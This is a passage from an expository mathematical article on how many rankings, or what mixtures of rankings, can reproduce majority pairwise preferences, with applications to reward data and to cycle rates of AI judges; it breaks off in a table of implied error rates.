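The true figure could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the last two columns. These figures are also worst cases. A pattern without a cycle needs one ranking however many items it has, and a nearly consistent rater's preferences over 100 items might need only three.

Counting gives a weak lower bound because many lists represent the same pattern. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, tighten it by considering only patterns in which the items' numbers of wins are as equal as possible. Someone who knows eight of nine rankings and how many comparisons each item wins overall can work out the pattern.

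The ninth ranking matters only for pairs on which the other eight split four to four. The item it ranks last loses all its split pairs, so that item must already have reached its win total. Any item that has reached its total must lose its remaining split pairs, so one can record those losses, set the item aside and repeat the argument until every pair has a winner. The ninth ranking therefore adds no possibilities beyond the choice of win totals.

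With this refinement, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan prove that nine rankings cannot reproduce every pattern of 90 items. The earlier count by Bachmeier and colleagues proved this only for 94 items. For small sets, direct searches are far more informative than counting. The companion paper, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), reports that the smallest pattern three rankings cannot reproduce has 8 items, and the smallest that five cannot reproduce has between 13 and 22.

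### Different lists for the same judgments

A majority representation is never unique. Adding any ranking and its reverse gives each item in every pair one extra vote, so the margins don't change. For example, Condorcet's three rankings still represent the mole question after adding BAC and its reverse, CAB. An analyst can therefore include any point of view in an explanation by also including its opposite. A pattern with a majority representation of three rankings also has one of every larger odd number.

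Asking for the shortest list removes these additions but sometimes leaves more than one answer. The original cycle has only one, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. At least two of the three rankings must agree with each of the three judgments, so there must be at least six agreements in total. Each ranking can agree with at most two judgments, so each must disagree with exactly one, and no two can disagree with the same one.

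With the fourth response, there are five shortest lists:

- ABDC, CABD and DBCA;
- ABDC, CABD and BDCA;
- ABDC, CADB and BDCA;
- ADBC, CABD and BDCA;
- ABDC, BCAD and DCAB.

The lists suggest different accounts of the people who judged. In the first four lists, one of the three rankers thinks C is the best response. In the last, nobody does, and A, B and D are each ranked first once. All three rankers prefer B to D in the second list, while one disagrees in each of the others. Pairwise judgments that record only the winner cannot distinguish between these accounts. Win rates can rule some of them out, since a unanimous preference is stronger than a two-to-one majority, but matching the strength of every preference is harder than matching its direction.

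The judgments do not show that the people behind them are consistent. Gil Kalai asked whether McGarvey's theorem still holds when the voters' preferences are not rankings. Shelah (2009), in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, answered this for voters who all hold the same pattern but with the items relabelled in different ways. Enough of these voters can produce any pattern by majority, unless every item in the pattern they hold wins exactly half of its comparisons.

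Consider one voter who holds the four-response pattern, including its cycle, and another who holds the same pattern with A and C exchanged. Both prefer B to D, and their votes on every other pair cancel, so they have the same effect as the two rankings in McGarvey's construction. Relabelling the items gives a similar pair of voters for any other judgment. Twelve voters, two for each of the six pairs of items, can therefore produce majorities that fit the ranking ABCD perfectly, even though all twelve have circular preferences.

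The three-item cycle is an exception to Shelah's result, because each response wins one of its two comparisons. Voters who hold only that cycle or its reverse can produce a cycle or a three-way tie, but never a ranking.

*What Majority Decisions Are Possible with Possible Abstaining* (Larson, Matteo and Shelah, 2018) extends the analysis to voters who may abstain on some pairs. It shows that no cycle can arise if every voter divides the items into good and bad, prefers every good item to every bad one, and abstains on pairs within the same group. A then beats B exactly when more voters call A good than call B good, so the number of voters who call an item good works as its score. The three people in Condorcet's table would produce a tie, not a cycle, if each marked only their favourite response as good.

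## What three and five rankings can and cannot reproduce

Three rankings can reproduce every pattern on up to seven items under majority rule. Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger showed this by computer in 2013, and Bachmeier and colleagues later confirmed it. For seven or fewer responses, the majority dimension is therefore three if the judgments contain a cycle and one if they do not, so it provides no further information about the raters.

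Some patterns on eight items need five rankings. Three rankings can reproduce all but 96 of the 6,880 patterns on eight items, counting patterns that differ only in the names of the items as one. As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan explain, all 96 contain a copy of the same set of 20 judgments, and no ranking agrees with more than 13 of the 20. Each judgment needs the support of two rankings, so reproducing the set takes 40 agreements, but three rankings provide at most 39. This is true whichever way the other eight judgments in the pattern go.

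The share of patterns that three rankings cannot reproduce rises quickly with the number of items. On nine items, three rankings cannot reproduce 17,674 of the 191,536 patterns, or about 9%. Most of these contain the same set of 20 judgments, and the other 1,054 contain at least one of 40 other sets that rule out three rankings in a similar way. On eleven items, three rankings cannot reproduce 58% of patterns, but five rankings can reproduce every pattern.

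### A test for three rankings

Bachmeier and colleagues found an exact test. Three rankings can reproduce a pattern without ties if and only if one can divide its judgments into an agreed group and a disputed group that meet these conditions:

- the agreed judgments are transitive;
- the disputed judgments contain no cycle;
- one could choose new directions for the disputed pairs that would make them transitive.

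The conditions come from looking at two of the three rankings together. The judgments on which these two agree follow the unanimity rule, so they are transitive. When the two disagree, their votes cancel and the third ranking decides. The disputed judgments therefore all fit the third ranking and contain no cycle.

The condition about new directions ensures that two rankings can disagree on exactly the disputed pairs. They could not do so if, for example, the disputed pairs among five items were AB, BC, CD, DE and EA, which form a ring. A ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, and a ranking that reversed the first two pairs would reverse A and C as well. But AC is not a disputed pair. The same argument applies all the way around the ring, so each item must be above both of its neighbours or below both. These two positions would have to alternate, which is impossible in a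 ring with an odd number of items.

The mole question with four responses passes the test. People prefer A to B, B to C, C to A, A to D, B to D, and D to C. C over A can serve as the only agreed judgment. The other five contain no cycle, because they all fit the ranking ABDC. They are not transitive, but they become transitive if they are redirected so that A and C are both above B, and all three are above D. Adding C over A to these new directions gives the ranking CABD. Reversing the new directions while keeping C over A gives DBCA. Together with ABDC, these rankings make up one of the pattern's five shortest lists.

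*Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (Brandt and Frank, 2026) gives a more symmetrical version of the test. It divides the judgments into three groups, one for each ranker, so that no two groups together contain a cycle. Each ranker may reject judgments in their own group but must agree with all those in the other two, so every judgment has at least two rankings in its favour. For the four responses, one ranker rejects C over A, another rejects B over C and D over C, and the third rejects A over B, A over D and B over D.

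Neither version gives a fast method, because the judgments can be divided in so many ways. Eight items form 28 pairs, which can be split into two groups in about 268 million ways. Bachmeier and colleagues wrote a program to try these divisions, and it took almost nine minutes on an average pattern of eight items.

### Computing the smallest number

A more efficient approach uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values meeting a list of logical conditions. Bachmeier and colleagues used one to answer the same question about eight items in less than a tenth of a second.

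In Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's compact version, each combination of a ranking and a judgment has one variable, which is true if the ranking disagrees with the judgment. The conditions are of two kinds:

- fewer than half of the rankings disagree with any judgment;
- no ranking puts three items in a cycle.

Excluding three-item cycles also excludes longer ones. Five rankings of 22 items require 1,155 variables and 17,710 conditions. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, those values give the rankings. If it proves that no such values exist, the pattern needs more rankings. The smallest number of rankings that reproduces a pattern without ties is always odd, so one tries one ranking, then three, then five.

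Bachmeier and colleagues also shorten the work by dividing patterns into clusters, which are sets of items that all compare in the same way with each item outside the set. They solve each cluster separately, then solve the pattern that remains when a single item replaces each cluster. The majority dimension of the whole pattern is the largest number of rankings needed in any of these steps. For example, a 99-item pattern made of 33 three-item cycles, each entirely above the next, needs only three rankings.

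On the computer used for the tests, checking whether three rankings could reproduce a random pattern of 100 items took 12.5 seconds on average. Checking for five rankings took half a second with 20 items and 19 seconds with 23.

No method is likely to decide quickly, for every pattern, whether a given number of rankings is enough when that number is three or more. The problem is easy for two rankings, but its difficulty for any fixed larger number was still unknown when Bachmeier and colleagues wrote in 2017. In November 2026, Brandt and Frank proved that it is NP-complete for each of these numbers. A proposed list of rankings can be checked quickly, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The AI model ChatGPT Astra 6.2 found the proof for three rankings, and Claude Fable 5.2 extended it to larger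 numbers.

The proof for three rankings starts from an NP-complete puzzle. The puzzle is to give each variable the value 1 or 2 so that no listed triple has three equal values. Brandt and Frank translate a puzzle with m triples into a pattern of 10m + 7 items. Some items force one ranking to put the rest in a prescribed order. The other two rankings stand for the values 1 and 2, and a variable takes the value of a ranking that places all of that variable's items above a certain marker. Three rankings can reproduce the pattern if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

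Some sets of judgments, such as the 20 on eight items, rule out three rankings. One consequence of the result is that no finite list of such forbidden patterns can identify every case that three rankings cannot reproduce, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. The result concerns the hardest cases as patterns grow, so it does not prevent a solver from handling a few dozen responses.

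### Five rankings and the Paley patterns

Five rankings can reproduce all of the about 154 billion patterns on 12 items. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved this by taking each of the 904 million patterns on 11 items and adding a twelfth item in all 2,048 possible ways. To avoid a separate search for each result, their program started with five rankings of the first 11 items and recorded every pattern it could obtain by inserting the twelfth at different places. This usually covered all 2,048.

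Researchers have found nine patterns on 22 items that five rankings cannot reproduce. Nobody knows whether an exception with fewer items exists. Searches of several families of 21-item patterns have found none, but there are about 3 × 10⁴³ patterns of that size.

The exceptions are closely related to the *Paley patterns*, which are extremely balanced. The smallest useful example has seven items, A to G, arranged in a circle, where each beats the items one, two and four places further on. These distances are the nonzero remainders when square numbers are divided by seven. Each item beats three others, and for any two items, exactly one item loses to both. The rankings BCDEFGA, FACEGBD and GDAEBFC reproduce this pattern.

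The Paley pattern on 23 items works the same way, with each item beating those 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18 places further on. Each item beats 11 others and loses to the other 11, and for any two items, exactly five others lose to both. Bachmeier and colleagues ran their solver on this pattern for six weeks in total without getting an answer. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan have since proved that five rankings cannot reproduce it, so it needs at least seven.

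There are about 10¹¹² ways to list five rankings of 23 items, too many to try one by one, so the search starts with just five of the items. Five rankings can order these in 8,031 ways that give the right judgments. Renaming the items can map any judgment in the pattern onto any other, and this symmetry reduces the number of starting points to 2,591. From each one, the program inserts the remaining items one at a time, always choosing the item with the fewest possible positions, and backtracks as soon as any item has no possible position. None of the starting points can be extended to all 23 items. The search takes about 34 hours of processor time.

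A search could also find nothing because of a mistake in the program, so Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan produced a second proof that a computer can check. They divided the problem into cases, used symmetry to reduce these to 343,896, and had a satisfiability solver produce a proof that each one is impossible. A separate program checked every step, along with a proof that the original cases cover all possibilities. People still have to check the short arguments for skipping symmetrical cases. Two of the nine exceptions on 22 items have proofs of this kind, so the limit of 22 does not depend on trusting the search program.

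Reversing any single judgment in the 23-item Paley pattern produces a pattern that five rankings can reproduce. The Paley pattern's symmetry makes all 253 reversals equivalent, so one example proves this, and a search found five rankings that reproduce one of the altered patterns. Those rankings agree with the original pattern on 252 of its 253 judgments. A single slip by a rater can therefore change the majority dimension. But reversing one judgment in a 22-item exception produced another exception, the ninth on the list.

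### Why balance matters more than cycles

Three rankings can reproduce some patterns that contain many cycles. Suppose 23 items stand in a circle and each beats the next 11. This pattern has 506 three-item cycles, the most possible with 23 items and the same number as the Paley pattern. Three rankings can reproduce it because, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show, they can reproduce any pattern in which each item beats an unbroken run of the items that follow it around a circle.

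With five items arranged in a circle, each beating the next two, the rankings ABCDE, DEABC and CEBDA are enough. ABCDE and DEABC both follow the circle but start at different items. They agree on every pair among A, B and C, and on D and E. CEBDA breaks the tie on the remaining pairs.

In the circular pattern of 23 items, two neighbours both beat the same ten items, while two items on opposite sides of the circle have no wins in common. In the Paley pattern, every pair of items has five wins in common. A ranking that follows the circle agrees with 187 of the circular pattern's 253 judgments, but no ranking agrees with more than 161 in the Paley pattern.

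Five rankings cannot reproduce any of the 37 patterns on 23 items that have the same balance as the Paley pattern. Because 32 of these patterns have no symmetry, symmetry does not explain why the Paley pattern is out of reach. On smaller sets, balance alone does not prevent five rankings from reproducing a pattern. Five rankings can reproduce both patterns with this kind of balance on 19 items, but only if at least one judgment has a majority larger than three votes to two.

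### Majorities in real data

Real majority patterns rarely need more than three rankings. Bachmeier and colleagues examined PrefLib, a public library of preference data that covers films, sushi, Formula 1 results and elections. At the time, it held 354 majority patterns without ties, from groups of 4 to 44,000 voters. Of these, 294 needed only one ranking and 58 needed three. Of the other two, one with 240 items needed five rankings, and the solver had not finished with the other, which had 242 items, after a day.

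Patterns with ties needed more rankings. Bachmeier and colleagues could solve 85 such patterns, all with at most 40 items, and some needed as many as eight rankings.

Five rankings were enough for every solved pattern without ties, but five are always enough for 12 or fewer items. The finding that 83% of the patterns needed only one is more informative. Simulations by Bachmeier and colleagues suggest why real groups might need so few rankings. The table gives the average number needed across 30 simulated patterns of each kind. The top row uses random judgments, and the other rows use the majority preferences of 51 simulated voters.

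| Source of the judgments | 9 items | 15 items | 21 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice on every pair | 3.13 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Voters with random rankings | 3.00 | 3.27 | 4.47 |
| Voters whose rankings vary around a shared one | 2.67 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Voters who prefer items near them on a two-dimensional map | 1.60 | 2.67 | 2.87 |

Even voters with little in common usually produce majorities that a few rankings can represent. A majority dimension of three is therefore not evidence that a population contains three groups. In these simulations, it means that three rankings can reproduce the majorities of 51 people who may all hold different rankings.

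The survey gives some reason to expect that, if many people compared every pair of responses to a prompt, one or three rankings would usually reproduce the majority judgments. It is much weaker evidence about the reward data that developers actually collect. A data set may have only one judgment for each pair, so a single careless rater can create a cycle that other raters would have outvoted. Many pairs may also have no judgment at all. If each prompt has only two responses, no cycle is possible. With three to seven responses, three rankings can always reproduce the judgments, even if raters clicked at random.

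### Three items that cover the rest

Alon, Brightwell and colleagues (2005) proved in *Dominating Sets in k-Majority Tournaments* that any pattern three rankings can reproduce, however large, contains a set of at most three items such that every other item loses to at least one of them. They call these patterns 2-majority tournaments, because two votes out of three make a majority. If no item beats all the others, one can choose three such items that form a cycle, as A, B and C do in the mole question with four responses.

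The proof finds the covering items from the rankings, here numbered 1 to 3. Let P be the lowest item in ranking 3 for which some item Q, either P itself or an item below it, beats everything above P. If nothing is above P, then P beats every other item. Otherwise, among the items above P in ranking 3, let R be the one that ranking 1 puts highest and S the one that ranking 2 puts highest. Every item then loses to one of these four, unless it is P itself:

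- Items above P in ranking 3 lose to Q.
- An item below P in ranking 3 can beat both R and S only by being above R in ranking 1 and above S in ranking 2. It then beats everything above P. It must lose to P, because otherwise the search for the lowest suitable item would have continued past P.
- All other items below P lose to R or S.

One of R and S is unnecessary. If Q is P, then P beats every other item. Otherwise P beats Q, so it is above Q in ranking 3 and in either ranking 1 or ranking 2. If it is ranking 2, then P is also above S there, because Q is above S. P is then above, in both ranking 2 and ranking 3, every item that S was needed to cover. It therefore beats all those items, so S can be dropped, leaving P, Q and R.

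Two items are not always enough to form a covering set. In the Paley pattern on seven items, any two items both lose to some third item, as A and B do to G. Alon and colleagues showed that with five rankings a covering set sometimes needs at least four items, and Fidler proved in 2011 that it never needs more than 12.

The theorem can rule out three rankings without a search for them. If, for every set of three items, some other item beats all three, then no three rankings can reproduce the pattern.

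## Representing how strongly each item is preferred

A pattern records only which item wins each pair, so a win by two votes to one counts the same as a win by 99 to one. For every pattern, some list of rankings reproduces the winner of each pair, but often no list reproduces how strongly each winner is preferred.

A *mixture of rankings* gives each ranking a weight, and the weights sum to one. Each judgment follows a ranking drawn at random according to these weights, so the win rate of A over B is the total weight of the rankings that place A above B. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) applies this model to one person whose ranking varies from moment to moment. The weights can also be shares of a population. In both cases, the same weights must apply to every pair, which may not hold if different raters judge different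 pairs.

### Win rates around a cycle

No ranking agrees with all three steps of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, because it would have to put A above itself. Each ranking therefore adds at most twice its weight to the sum of the three win rates. Since the weights sum to one,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the *triangle inequality*. The sum is also at least 1, because every ranking agrees with at least one step.

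If each response to the mole question beat the next in 90% of judgments, the three win rates would sum to 2.7. No mixture of rankings could produce them, because the sum can be at most 2. Three equal win rates can therefore be at most two thirds each, and Condorcet's three rankings with equal weights reach that limit. If the win rates in a cycle are unequal, at most one can be 75% or more, because two that high would leave at most 50% for the third, which is not a majority.

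A person with three consistent criteria can still exceed the limit. The earlier reader, who always chooses the item that wins on at least two of accuracy, brevity and kindness, follows the cycle every time. A reader who picks one of these criteria at random for each comparison follows it two thirds of the time. Both readers have the same rankings and the same majority preferences, but repeating the questions would distinguish them. A cycle above the limit is therefore evidence against a fixed mixture of rankings, though the person may still be combining consistent rankings in some other way.

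Longer cycles can have higher win rates, because a ranking can agree with every step but one. For example, ten items in a circle each beat the next 90% of the time in a mixture of ten equally weighted rankings that follow the circle, each starting at a different item. Preferences between items further apart are weaker. An item beats the one four places further on only 60% of the time, and it ties with the item opposite.

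Win rates can also violate the triangle inequality when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Since 10% of rankers disagree with each preference, at least 80% hold both and must also put A above C. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no mixture of rankings can produce these win rates, even though the ranking ABC agrees with the majority on every pair.

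The Bradley–Terry model is much stricter than a mixture. Given the same two win rates of 90%, it requires A to beat C 98.8% of the time, whereas a mixture allows anything from 80% to 100%. Mixtures can therefore fit some data that no scores fit, even when the data contain no cycles. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C two thirds of the time, but A beats C three fifths of the time. Fifteen rankers produce exactly these win rates if nine rank the items ABC, four rank them CBA, one ranks them BCA and one ranks them CAB.

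### The set of achievable win rates

The three win rates for A, B and C can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a cube. The cube's eight corners are the eight patterns of unanimous preference. Six of these corners are rankings, and mixtures of rankings fill the solid between them. The triangle inequality cuts off the corner for the cycle, and the lower limit of 1 cuts off the corner for its reverse. Each cut removes a sixth of the cube, so no mixture of rankings can produce the win rates in a third of the cube.

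A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 win rates, so the achievable combinations form a solid in that many dimensions. Mathematicians call this solid the *linear ordering polytope* (a polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions). Its corners are the n! rankings, and each face corresponds to an inequality that the win rates must satisfy.

With up to five items, win rates are achievable whenever they lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy the triangle inequality in both directions for every three items. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) credits this result to Dridi, who also showed in 1980 that these conditions are not enough for six or more items.

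Dushnik and Miller's example of drafts and revisions shows that the triangle inequality is not sufficient for six items. Suppose three texts each have a draft and a revision. Raters always prefer a revision to the drafts of the other two texts but split evenly on every other pair. The win rates among any three of the six items satisfy the triangle inequality. But, as before, a ranking that respects the unanimous preferences can put at most one draft above its own revision, so the shares of rankers who prefer each draft to its own revision can sum to at most 1 across the three texts. Even splits would make them sum to 1.5, so no mixture of rankings produces these win rates.

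The number of inequalities grows very quickly with the number of items. Doignon and Rexhep list 40 for five items, 910 for six and 87,472 for seven. Only 70 of the 910 are triangle inequalities or simply require a single win rate to be between 0 and 1. For eight items there are at least 488,602,996, and Davis-Stober and colleagues knew of no complete list for more than seven items.

A cleverer test is unlikely to avoid the difficulty altogether. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether any mixture produces a given set of win rates is NP-hard, even when the win rates are known exactly. The proof shows that a fast test could be turned into a fast way to find the ranking that disagrees with the fewest judgments, a well-known NP-hard problem.

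The problem is still manageable for a few dozen items. One standard method starts with a few rankings and finds the mixture that comes closest to the observed win rates. It then searches for another ranking that would bring the mixture closer, adds it, and repeats until no other ranking would.

The search for the next ranking is the slow step. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, speed it up by treating a ranking as a path that starts from an empty set and adds one item at a time. With 25 items, their program works with about 34 million sets instead of 10²⁵ rankings. In tests on simulated win rates with a single consumer graphics card, it took less than a second for 25 items. The hardest case with 35 items took about two hours, while older methods had not finished after a week. Memory limits kept the program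 from handling more than 35 items.

Chang and colleagues also tested choices made by two AI systems, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Neither system's choices fit any mixture of rankings, though DeepSeek's came significantly closer. A developer who uses AI systems as raters therefore cannot assume that a mixture describes the systems' judgments.

### How many rankings the win rates need

Five rankings are enough to reproduce the directions of any pattern on ten items. Reproducing achievable win rates on ten items can take 46.

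The number comes from counting equations. A mixture must match 45 win rates, and its weights must sum to one, which makes 46 equations. A mixture of more than 46 rankings has more weights than equations, so one can shift weight between rankings without changing any win rate. Shifting until some weight reaches zero removes a ranking, and repeating this leaves at most 46. For n items, the same argument gives a bound of n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, which Halpern and colleagues derive from Carathéodory's theorem, a general result in geometry.

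Almost all achievable combinations of win rates on ten items need the full 46 rankings, whereas most bounds on the number of rankings needed for directions describe only the worst case. A mixture of 45 rankings has only 44 weights that can vary freely, because the weights must sum to one, so it can match all 45 win rates only by coincidence.

Far fewer rankings are enough for an approximate match. Halpern and colleagues draw k rankers at random from the true mixture and give them equal weights. If one item beats another with probability p, the share of drawn rankers who prefer it has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw must do as well as the average, so some list of k rankings has a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k) across all pairs. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most 10 percentage points with 25 rankings and 5 with 100, however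 many items there are, though individual pairs can have larger errors.

The data often justify only an approximate match. If 100 people judge a pair on which the population is evenly split, the observed win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Matching that rate exactly would fit the sampling error as well as the preferences.

### Margins counted in rankings

The triangle inequality seems to conflict with a theorem that Debord proved in 1987. Each ranking in a list adds one to the margin on a pair or subtracts one, so the margins are all odd if the list has an odd number of rankings and all even otherwise. Debord's theorem, as stated in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020), is that any margins that are all odd or all even come from some list of rankings.

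McGarvey's construction uses two rankings for each judgment. Each repetition of the two adds two to that judgment's margin and leaves the others unchanged, so the construction can produce any set of even margins. To produce a set of odd margins, one can start with any single ranking. The differences between its margins and the desired ones are all even, so adding McGarvey's pairs of rankings can close them.

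Among ten rankers, a win rate of 90% means nine votes to one, a margin of eight. By Debord's theorem, some list of rankings has a margin of eight at every step of the cycle on the mole question. But that list needs at least 24 rankings, because the three margins sum to 24 and each ranking adds at most one to the sum, since it agrees with at most two steps and disagrees with at least one. Eight copies each of ABC, BCA and CAB produce these margins, with 16 votes to eight at each step. The win rate therefore falls to two thirds, as the triangle inequality requires.

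Debord's theorem allows any margin because it doesn't limit the number of rankings. A list of rankings can always make one preference three times as strong as another, but both may have to be weak.

Debord's theorem also doesn't show how likely the margins are. Harrison-Trainor shows that when many voters each pick a ranking uniformly at random, more cyclic sets of margins are less likely. With three items, such voters produce a majority cycle about 9% of the time.

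### The largest margins a pattern allows

In 2009, Shepardson and Tovey proposed a measure of how strong the majorities in a pattern can be. A pattern's *predictability* is the largest share for which some set of rankings can give every judgment in the pattern at least that much support. For the cycle on the mole question, it is two thirds.

One can also define predictability through a game. An edge player picks one of the judgments in the pattern, and an order player picks a ranking without knowing that choice. The order player wins if the ranking agrees with the judgment. Both players may choose at random, so the order player's strategy is a mixture of rankings. The mixture's chance of winning against a judgment is that judgment's win rate. Predictability is the highest chance of winning that a mixture can guarantee, whichever judgment the edge player picks.

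Each of the edge player's strategies sets an upper limit on the score the order player can guarantee. On the mole question, if the edge player picks each of the three judgments a third of the time, the order player can score at most two thirds, because no ranking agrees with more than two of them. The order player can guarantee two thirds by picking ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best guarantee equals the lowest upper limit in every such game.

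A pattern without a cycle has a predictability of 1. Any other pattern contains a cycle of three items, so its predictability is at most two thirds. So if a pattern contains a cycle and every observed win rate is above two thirds, one can rule out a mixture without further calculation.

The known constructions for representing the direction of each preference give very small margins. With 100 items, McGarvey's construction uses 9,900 rankings and supports each judgment by a margin of two, or 0.02% of the rankings. Fiol's uses 95 rankings and guarantees a margin of only one, or about 1%.

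In *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* (2002), Alon proved that much larger margins are possible when there are many items. Every pattern on n items has a list of rankings in which each margin is at least a fraction c/√n of the rankings, where c is a positive constant independent of n and the pattern. The list needs at most a constant times n log n rankings.

The proof first shows that, whatever weights the edge player gives to the judgments, some ranking agrees with at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n) of the total weight. If one picks a random half of a group of items, another item's wins and losses against that half usually do not cancel exactly. Alon uses these imbalances to find two groups where the judgments favour the first over the second. A ranking that puts the first group above the second agrees with more than half of the weight between them, and a random order for everything else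 agrees with half of the remaining weight on average.

Whatever strategy the edge player uses, the order player can therefore win with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n). By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of rankings guarantees this probability against every judgment. Drawing enough rankings at random from this mixture then gives a list in which every judgment keeps at least half of its guaranteed surplus over 1/2.

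Alon also showed that, for almost all patterns, no mixture of rankings can give every judgment a margin larger than a constant times 1/√n. This follows from de la Vega's result that, in almost all large patterns, no ranking agrees with more than half of the judgments plus a constant times n^(3/2). There are about n²/2 judgments, so the excess over half is at most a constant times 1/√n of them. A mixture's average agreement with the judgments cannot exceed that of its best ranking, so at least one judgment must have a margin this small.

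The actual margins can be much larger than the proof guarantees. In the Paley patterns, the largest margin that every judgment can have at once is 27% of the rankings for 23 items and 20% for 43 items, or about 1.3/√n in both cases. Alon's bound improves when raters compare only some of the pairs. If no item appears in more than d comparisons, √d replaces √n, so the guarantee no longer depends on the total number of items.

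Alon does not discuss it, but one can infer from his theorem that confirming a typical large pattern takes many judgments. Suppose the judgments come from a mixture of rankings over n items in which every margin is 1/√n. With 100 items, each margin is 10%, so each win rate is 55%. It takes about 400 judgments for each pair to put 55% two standard errors above an even split. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving the margin quadruples the number needed. The number of judgments needed per pair therefore grows in proportion to n.

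Collecting 400 judgments for each of the 4,950 pairs would require nearly two million in total. About 110 pairs would still probably show the wrong winner by chance, so confirming the whole pattern would take even more. This estimate applies to patterns with no overall order. When raters broadly agree on which responses are good, the margins are much larger, and confirming their preferences takes far fewer judgments.

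### Why predictability does not settle the number of rankings

If three rankings reproduce a pattern, at least two of them support each judgment, so the predictability is at least two thirds. For five rankings the threshold is three fifths, and for any odd number k it is (k + 1)/(2k). If the predictability is below this threshold, k rankings cannot reproduce the pattern.

The 96 patterns on eight items that three rankings cannot reproduce all fall below the two-thirds threshold. If the edge player picks at random among the 20 judgments these patterns share, the order player can win with probability at most 13/20, or 65%. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan note that every other pattern with a cycle on eight or fewer items reaches exactly two thirds, so the test is always correct for sets of up to eight items.

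Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved that reaching the threshold is not always enough, answering a question posed by Shepardson and Tovey. Exactly 1,013 patterns on ten items have a predictability of two thirds but need five rankings, and no pattern on fewer items has both properties.

One counterexample has 11 items in a circle, each beating those 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places further on. Six rankings can support every judgment by four votes to two, exactly two thirds. No three rankings support every judgment by two votes to one, though the proportion is the same. Predictability allows rankings to have any weights, including fractions, while the majority dimension counts whole rankings. Another pattern on 11 items needs at least nine rankings to give every judgment two thirds of the votes.

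With three rankings, the test can fail only when the predictability is exactly two thirds, because no pattern with a cycle has a higher predictability. With five rankings, the test can fail above the threshold of three fifths. For example, the Paley pattern on 43 items has a predictability of 181/301, or about 60.1%, but five rankings cannot reproduce it.

The proof for 43 items relies on the five rankings having few agreements to spare. There are 903 judgments, and at least three rankings must agree with each, so the rankings must provide at least 2,709 agreements in total. No ranking agrees with more than 543 judgments, so five provide at most 2,715. At least two of the five must therefore agree with 542 or 543 judgments each.

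Every three-item cycle further restricts which five rankings can be combined. At most two rankings may disagree with each of its three steps, which allows at most six disagreements in all. Each of the five rankings disagrees with at least one step, so at most one can disagree with two. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan checked the more than 1.6 billion rankings that agree with at least 542 judgments. Any two of these rankings both disagree with two steps of some cycle, so no two can belong to the same list of five.

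The Paley patterns on 11 and 23 items show even more clearly that predictability does not determine the number of rankings needed. Both have a predictability of 7/11, or about 63.6%. Five rankings can reproduce the 11-item pattern but not the 23-item one. It is still unknown whether a predictability above the threshold is enough for seven or more rankings.

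## Rater error: telling a mistake from a second ranking

A rater who holds the ranking ABC may still pick C over A by mistake. One ranking plus errors is therefore the main alternative to any explanation with several rankers. The two explanations predict different numbers of cycles, and their predictions about repeated questions differ even more.

### How often errors produce a cycle

Suppose the rater's true ranking is ABC, and each judgment comes out backwards with probability e, independently of the others. Two combinations of errors produce a cycle:

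- Only the judgment on A and C is wrong. This gives the cycle from the mole question and has probability e(1 − e)².
- The judgments on A and B and on B and C are wrong, but the one on A and C is right. This gives the reverse cycle and has probability e²(1 − e).

The two probabilities add up to e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%, 9% of triples look cyclic. With an error rate of 50%, the rater is choosing at random, and the formula gives 25%, as expected when two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic.

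Most errors do not create a cycle. At an error rate of 10%, about 27% of triples contain at least one error, but only 9% contain a cycle. In the other 18%, the errors turn ABC into another consistent ranking, such as BAC, so the three judgments alone are not enough to detect them.

Real error rates depend on how close the responses are in quality. Suppose A and B are almost equally good, so the rater gets that pair wrong 40% of the time. C is clearly worse than both, and the rater gets each comparison with C wrong only 2% of the time. The cycle rate is then 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2%. The error rate between A and B doesn't affect it, because whichever of them wins, a cycle requires C to beat the winner and lose to the loser. If all three responses are so close that every error rate is 40%, the cycle rate rises to 24%. This fits earlier research on AI judges, cited in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026),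 which found that cycles are more common among items of similar quality.

### Cycle rates of AI judges

Having an AI model judge every pair in a set takes little effort, so its cycles are easy to count. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three AI judges on long answers to questions. The share of triples with a cycle was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

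*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in 5–9% of evaluations, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each evaluation covers four responses and counts as cyclic if it contains any cycle. These figures are therefore not directly comparable to the 9% that the formula gives for a single triple at an error rate of 10%. Four responses contain four triples, and with independent errors at that rate, about 25% of such sets would contain a cycle.

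The table converts each reported rate into the error rate that would produce it, if errors were independent and equally likely on every pair.

| Judge | What the rate counts | Cycle rate | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | triples | 4.7% | 4.9% |
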